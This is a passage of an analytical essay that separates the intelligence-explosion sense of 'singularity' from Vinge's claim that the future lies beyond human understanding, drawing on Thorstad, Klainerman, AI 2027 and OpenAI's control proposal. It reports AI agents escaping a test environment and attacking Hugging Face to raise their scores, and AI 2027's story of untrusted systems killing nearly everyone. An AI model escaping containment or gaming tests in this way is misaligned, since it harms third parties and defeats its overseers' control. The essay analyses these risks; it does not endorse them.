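In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence but objects to the claim that their intelligence would then grow explosively. An explosion requires growth to keep speeding up while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, and he thinks so unusual a claim needs unusually strong evidence. Even doubling every two years would hardly be an explosion, since intelligence would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

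He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies kept increasing their research effort as the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold.

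The estimates of r already account for good ideas getting harder to find. At r = 1.2, each doubling of software takes 78% more research than the last, but progress still accelerates because the number of AI researchers doubles too. Human chip designers did not multiply whenever chips improved, so a history of steady progress sustained by rising effort does not show what would happen if the product did the research. Davidson and colleagues use the same sort of history to support acceleration, since each doubling of research on computer hardware has produced roughly five doublings of computing per dollar.

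Thorstad's demand for evidence that growth will last is harder to meet. A 10^13-fold improvement takes about 43 doublings. Estimates of r come from past progress, but r could fall as progress continues. If r were 1.2 for the first ten doublings and 0.6 for the next thirty, acceleration would stop at about a thousandfold improvement.

He also asks what exactly is growing. Computing hardware that doubled every two years for fifty years improved about 33 million times, but it would be strange to say that machines became 33 million times more intelligent. The same goes for software. If a thousandfold gain in effective compute produces one jump like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, a thousandfold gain in 19 months would produce one such jump, which is large but perhaps less than "explosion" suggests. It would still start from models that already prove theorems the best people to study them had failed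 to prove.

### Parts that do not yet sustain one another

Sergiu Klainerman accepts that AI systems now improve parts of themselves. AlphaZero got better at chess by playing against itself within a framework that people designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, rewrites its own software, tests each change, and sometimes becomes better at making further changes. AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train its own underlying language model. Klainerman thinks none of these systems comes close to general intelligence that sustains its own acceleration.

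Klainerman compares building a self-improving AI with creating life in a laboratory. After seventy years of work, chemists can make many of the components of a cell, but they cannot make the components keep one another going. A reaction that works alone may fail once other compounds are present. A living cell needs only materials and energy from outside, with nobody redesigning it. A self-improving AI would likewise have to run on computing power, electricity and data alone. Klainerman calls improving particular parts under human direction "a radically different achievement".

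The distinction is real, and the measurements of 2026 are consistent with it. No part of Anthropic's research had reached AL5, and METR's interviewees said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. But the comparison with chemistry fails in one respect. Chemists have no half-living cell to work on, whereas AI research is already a working loop in which people do the parts that machines cannot, so researchers can track how much people still contribute. Progress can also speed up before the loop is fully autonomous, since the 1.7-fold speedup, if METR is right, came from a loop that included people.

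Klainerman's other argument concerns new ideas. A machine learns by reducing a measure of error that someone has given it, and he asks what measure of error would have led to calculus or quantum mechanics. He expects that humans will keep making the major advances in AI that need new ideas for the foreseeable future. The bizarre new code in the machine proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is evidence against a strict version of this claim. It also isn't clear that the next few jumps in AI need ideas as new as calculus. If they need only a long series of modest improvements, his argument doesn't apply to them.

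### Chips and waiting

AI researchers need to run experiments as well as think, and experiments use chips and take time. This is a serious problem for the calculation with r, which assumed that twice as many AI researchers on the same chips would do twice as much research.

Suppose that half of a project's time goes on thinking and writing code, and the other half on waiting for experiments. If AI makes the first half 12 times faster, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the whole project goes about 1.85 times as fast. That is close to what METR found, so the two figures need not conflict. Even if thinking and coding took no time, the project would go only twice as fast. If real AI research is like that, the acceleration of 2026 is already near its ceiling, and only more chips could raise it much further.

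Limited computing would hold research back less if better thinking could replace some of it, for example if researchers chose fewer and smaller experiments. This is why forecasters care so much about research taste. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate, from data on four AI companies, how well research labour can replace computing. In one version of their analysis, it does so quite easily. In another, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, it hardly does so at all. Better software helps somewhat, because an experiment of a given size then needs less computing, but it doesn't help with ideas that people can test only on the largest models.

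Training a leading model takes about three months, so a software loop can't run faster than that unless it relies on improvements that need no new training run, such as better ways of using a finished model.

METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next twelve months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its picture of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the eleven weeks. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. McCandlish wrote that within weeks the company would publish its own account of the pace of its progress.

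## Does either claim follow from the other?

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. This estimate is about pace, and it would be the same whether people understood everything the new models did or hardly any of it. The limit thesis is about understanding and does not specify a rate of progress. The two claims also differ in form and in the evidence that counts for or against them.

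| | Limit thesis | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | What unaltered people can think about the future | How fast machine intelligence grows |
| Form | A claim about what human minds cannot do | Usually a probability that something will happen by a date |
| Evidence | What people manage to learn from stronger minds, and arguments about concepts and language | Measured trends, and estimates of how much research each improvement takes |
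| How it loses support | People keep coming to understand what greater minds do | The date passes, or progress slows |

The limit thesis is a modal claim, meaning it concerns what can happen as well as what does. Nobody in a certain village may learn Finnish this year, although everybody there could. Similarly, the limit thesis could be false even if people never understand a superintelligence's work, because they might still be able to.

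A forecast of an intelligence explosion can fail when its date passes without one, provided the forecaster doesn't move the date. Bostrom observed in 2014 that the expected arrival of human-level machines had receded by one year per year since the 1940s, and was usually about two decades away. He thought two decades suited forecasters because it is near enough to attract attention and may be about as long as they have left in their careers. The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 is too near to give forecasters that protection. The limit thesis is very hard to refute, because however many of a machine's ideas people learned, there might always be another that they couldn't.

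Both claims depend on greater-than-human minds arriving. If machines never surpass human ability, there will be no intelligence explosion, and the limit thesis will remain untested.

### Four cases

If neither claim follows from the other, each must be able to be true while the other is false.

Vinge believed both claims. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he wrote that the runaway might surprise even the researchers who set it off while "just tweaking some parameters", and that the future beyond it is opaque to us. But he did not argue that it is opaque because the runaway is fast. In the email discussion between Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he wrote that his two-point definition left the form of the posthuman world wide open. For planning purposes he distinguished a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no recognisable singularity. He thought a very hard takeoff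 was the most likely, but his claim about understanding would also have applied to a soft one.

The scenario *AI 2027* describes an intelligence explosion but places little limit on how far people can foresee its results. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story. By September 2027, a fictional company has an AI researcher better than any human, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps using the system despite signs that it cannot be trusted, and the system's successors kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company goes back to a model it can oversee and ends up with a superintelligence that obeys a small committee.

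In the story, people lose the ability to follow the machines. One model's internal language becomes as foreign to its predecessor as the predecessor's language was to people. But readers can still understand the machines' goals and why the company takes its risks.

An author can write that a machine found an irresistible argument without writing the argument, and a real explosion might depend on ideas that none of *AI 2027*'s five authors has had. The story therefore shows that an explosion is consistent with an intelligible future, but it is poor evidence that a real one would be intelligible.

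Hanson's emulated workers are a clearer example, because their minds are copies of human ones. If their economy doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, but every worker would still think like a person. Vinge conceded in the 1998 discussion that such copies "would not become much greater" in themselves by running faster. An explosion could also be gradual. According to AISafety.info, Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but expects a slow takeoff, which would give people more time to follow it.

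A limit could also arrive without an explosion. Damien Sullivan suggested in 1998 that people might dissolve into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist noticed only a modest rise in national output. For example, parents might alter their children's minds slightly in each of forty generations while the economy grew no faster than it does today. Each generation could talk easily to the one before, and no year would count as a takeoff. But someone who slept through those thousand years might wake unable to understand most people's thoughts, however patiently anyone explained them. Roden's people who think without words might drift away from the rest of us in a similar way.

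Yudkowsky relied on the same separation when he argued with Hanson in the exchange between Finney and colleagues. Leaving speed aside, he asked whether sceptics would accept that the world in a million or a billion years might be unknowable to us. Anyone who accepts this accepts something like the limit thesis and is disputing the timing.

Sullivan also argued that the change had already happened, since markets and companies do things beyond any single mind, and no one person fully understands a Boeing 747. But a 747, though complicated, is still within the reach of human thought, because somebody understands each part and could explain it to the others.

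The last combination, in which both claims are false, is harder to picture than it seems. Vinge's future without superintelligence, which in 1998 he rated the second most likely outcome, does not qualify, because it contains no greater mind against which to test the limit thesis. For both claims to be false, machines would have to surpass us, find good ideas increasingly hard to come by, and explain their ideas well enough for us to understand them. As far as we know, this could happen. Thorstad's fishing pond analogy makes the slowdown plausible, and Deutsch would expect us to understand the explanations.

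### From an explosion to the limit

Someone who expects an explosion and wants to conclude that the future lies beyond human thought needs three more premises, which are lines 2 to 4 here:

1. Machine intelligence will rise far above the human level.
2. The new minds will differ from ours in kind, and not only in speed or number.
3. What is different in kind about their thinking will affect outcomes that people care about.
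4. No explanation, and no interface that leaves people unaltered, will make that thinking understandable.
5. So people, as they are now, will be unable to understand some of what matters to them.

The calculations behind explosion forecasts leave out any difference in kind between human and machine minds. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers, but each may be no cleverer than the first. Vinge remarked that most speculation about superintelligence assumed minds that were only faster, and this is still largely true of forecasts that count speedups and hours of research.

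Mathematicians disagree about whether machines will also supply new concepts. In July 2026 the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman predicted that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and would propose new conjectures and useful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls this prediction irresponsible and expects people to go on supplying the concepts. If he is right, machines will produce many results in terms that people already use. Even if Tsimerman is right and machines add new terms, people can learn the definitions, as specialists learned the new code in the Unique Games proof.

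So the evidence to date concerns ideas that no one had thought of but that people turned out to be able to learn. We can't infer much from it about minds far beyond today's. Current models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so it would be surprising if their ideas were entirely foreign to us. A system that learned mostly from its own experiments might be different.

A superintelligence would obviously affect our lives, but the premise about outcomes requires that the part of its thinking we cannot follow would do so. Some thoughts may be very hard to follow and change almost nothing. Klainerman says that the AI solution to a famous problem about fluid equations constructs extremely complicated flows that teach us little about real fluids. People can also often judge an outcome without understanding its cause. If a machine designed a vaccine by reasoning that nobody could follow,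 a trial with 20,000 volunteers would still show whether it worked.

The premise is more plausible where nobody can run a trial. A government that let a machine redesign its institutions could not test the new ones in another country first. If people could not understand the reasons for the design, they might have no other way to judge it.

Machines can also do serious harm for reasons that anybody can understand. The forecasting newsletter Telling the Future describes how hundreds of AI agents got out of a supposedly isolated test environment in 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to try to improve their test scores. The attack surprised people even though they could understand the motive without any new concepts.

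An intelligence explosion bears most on the premise about whether explanation could bridge the gap, but it supports a weaker conclusion, that people would not have time to study most of what machines discover. Suppose machines produce 1,000 important results this year and twice as many each year after that, while people can study 1,000 a year. In the tenth year the machines produce 512,000 results, and people can study only about 0.2% of them, even if every one is easy to learn. The backlog of machine proofs in mathematics is an early example of this problem. Machines could write summaries, but they would also choose what to include, and people would have to trust those choices.

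An intelligence explosion is therefore a good reason to expect that people will not understand most of what happens, but a poor reason to think that it would be beyond their ability to understand. The distinction makes little difference to someone who has to approve a plan by Friday and would need a year of study to understand it. It would matter if progress slowed down, because people could then catch up on what they had not had time to study, but no delay would help them understand something beyond human thought.

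The case for line 1 has strengthened in 2026. Of the other three premises, only the one about explanation has any evidence so far, and most of it counts against the premise.

### From the limit to an explosion

The argument in the other direction is weaker still, because minds too different from ours for us to follow could arise without an explosion. The gap between goldfish and people, Vinge's favourite comparison, opened over hundreds of millions of years with no runaway process.

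In its strongest form, the limit thesis even contradicts forecasts of an intelligence explosion, since they predict what superhuman machines will do. It also contradicts a sceptic's prediction that the machines will run out of good ideas. Only forecasts about the period before the machines arrive would still be supported.

### What forecasters can still say

The milder forms of the thesis affect some statements about the period after takeoff much more than others. They hardly affect limits that come from physics, such as Lloyd's ceiling on computing. Forecasts based on what almost any agent needs, such as energy, are less secure but still reasonable. Forecasts about unaltered people also keep much of their support, because as long as such people exist, they will get hungry, fall ill and care about their children. Forecasts about particular inventions, alliances between states, or what goals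 the machines will develop lose the most support.

During the 1998 discussion, Mitchell Porter joked that he had discovered what would happen after the singularity "by the expedient of listing various possibilities and flipping a coin". Someone who can write such a list can do better than flip a coin by giving each item a probability and reserving some for outcomes missing from the list. If a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the true outcome is one nobody has thought of, four equally likely items on the list get 17.5% each instead of 25%. How much to reserve is a matter of judgment, but the share should grow the further a forecast goes past the arrival of greater minds.

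Kokotajlo and his co-authors told readers that their story was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterward, because AI's effects on the world would begin to compound in 2027. They compared forecasting superhuman AI to forecasting a third world war, and defended the attempt by pointing out that armies rehearse wars that have never happened. Vinge also speculated about the posthuman world, "usually after acknowledging that I shouldn't have any business doing so".

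Such warnings are honest, but readers easily forget them. *AI 2027* describes the events of 2028 in as much detail as those of 2025, so nothing in the story reminds readers that its authors are less confident about the later events. They say the better-supported part of the story ends this month.

Whether an opaque future is a reason for caution depends on how people use the idea. Hanson complained in 1998 that it had become a reason to stop thinking. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* used it to argue for caution, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports Altman's warning that systems "vastly beyond our understanding" might also be beyond our control. OpenAI added that people could lose control even of a system whose goals were exactly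 right.

The proposal treats the limit as something people can approach, measure and decide not to cross. OpenAI suggests measuring it with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better. OpenAI would combine this with other tests, and would base the rules for passing the first threshold on how well people can monitor a model.

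Perplexity measures capability, so it belongs with forecasts of an explosion. Using it to decide when machines are getting beyond our understanding assumes that understanding falls as capability rises. OpenAI says that its models have become harder to monitor as they have improved, which is some evidence for this assumption. But a model could be very good at predicting text and still explain itself well, or be mediocre and hard to understand. The tests of monitoring bear directly on the limit thesis, so it makes sense that the rules would depend on them.

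Bostrom's 1998 objection to Vinge implies that being unable to see past a singularity is not in itself a reason for caution. An argument for caution also requires knowing something about what lies beyond it, such as that some outcomes cannot be undone. The newsletter Telling the Future takes no position on whether a singularity is coming. Its forecaster worries more about the next few years, when a more capable group of agents than those that attacked Hugging Face might break into the banking system. People can think about that danger and prepare for it now.

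### "Past the event horizon"

Public figures mostly use the word "singularity" without saying which claim they mean. On 23 February 2025 Elon Musk posted, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." According to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk's big warning on the AI 'singularity'*, Musk means the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence, which is a claim about ability. But in a 2023 interview he also said it would be very difficult to predict what would happen then, which is closer to Vinge's claim.

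Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) joins the two ideas in its opening sentence, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon limits what outsiders can see, while a takeoff concerns speed. Fortune (2025) took the horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, which makes both halves of the sentence about growth. Klainerman reads it as a point of no return, which, unlike Fortune's reading, matches a real property of black holes.

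The rest of Altman's essay consists largely of predictions, which is hard to explain if a horizon hides what lies beyond it. He expected systems that could work out novel insights in 2026, which the machine proofs have since confirmed, and perhaps robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027. As robots build more robots and data centres, he expects the cost of intelligence to fall nearly to the cost of electricity. He thinks whole classes of jobs will disappear, but that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. He finds it hard to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, but that is the ordinary difficulty of predicting inventions. He writes that "the dark areas are receding fast", which does not describe an opaque wall.

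In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman describes progress as a smooth exponential curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Something that doubles every year will be about a thousand times larger in ten years, and ten years ago it was about a thousandth of its present size. This is true at every point on the curve, so no date on it is special and it has no horizon. Altman therefore uses "singularity" to mean something close to the denial of Vinge's claim.

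Altman's predictions could still be right. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects instead that Altman is trying to persuade readers that things will be fine when by default they won't be. Both men make claims about the future, which neither could do if it were beyond human thought.

By July 2026 Altman was saying on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity", and that it would be "hugely positive". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained the term as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. Someone using the word in Vinge's strong sense would have no grounds for calling it positive. The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026) combined both meanings, defining the term as change so fast that predictions become useless, together with AI that surpasses human intelligence.

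Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complains that, as far as he knows, none of the executives has defined the word. He considers several definitions, including growth beyond human control, people merging with machines, and a moment after which nobody can see ahead, and thinks none of these has happened. He is right to take the definitions one at a time, because they need different evidence. METR's figures support the claim that AI is speeding up AI research, but they don't show that anyone has lost the ability to think about what comes next.

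Bostrom gave this kind of confusion as one reason for avoiding the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence*. He thought he could be clearer without it, since most of its many senses, and its "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura", had nothing to do with his argument. Yudkowsky also advised readers to forget the word, because it had picked up unsavoury connotations and the kind of singularity he worked on had little to do with trends in computer hardware.

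Bostrom reports Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled about every 224,000 years when people were hunter-gatherers, every 909 years when they farmed, and every 6.3 years once they industrialized. Another jump of the same size would make the economy double about every two weeks. Bostrom places little weight on this pattern because he thinks there are stronger reasons to take machine superintelligence seriously. A reader can accept or reject a doubling time of two weeks without holding any view about what people could understand.

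"Intelligence explosion" and "takeoff", the terms that replaced "singularity", both describe growth. This left Vinge's claim about understanding without a common name.
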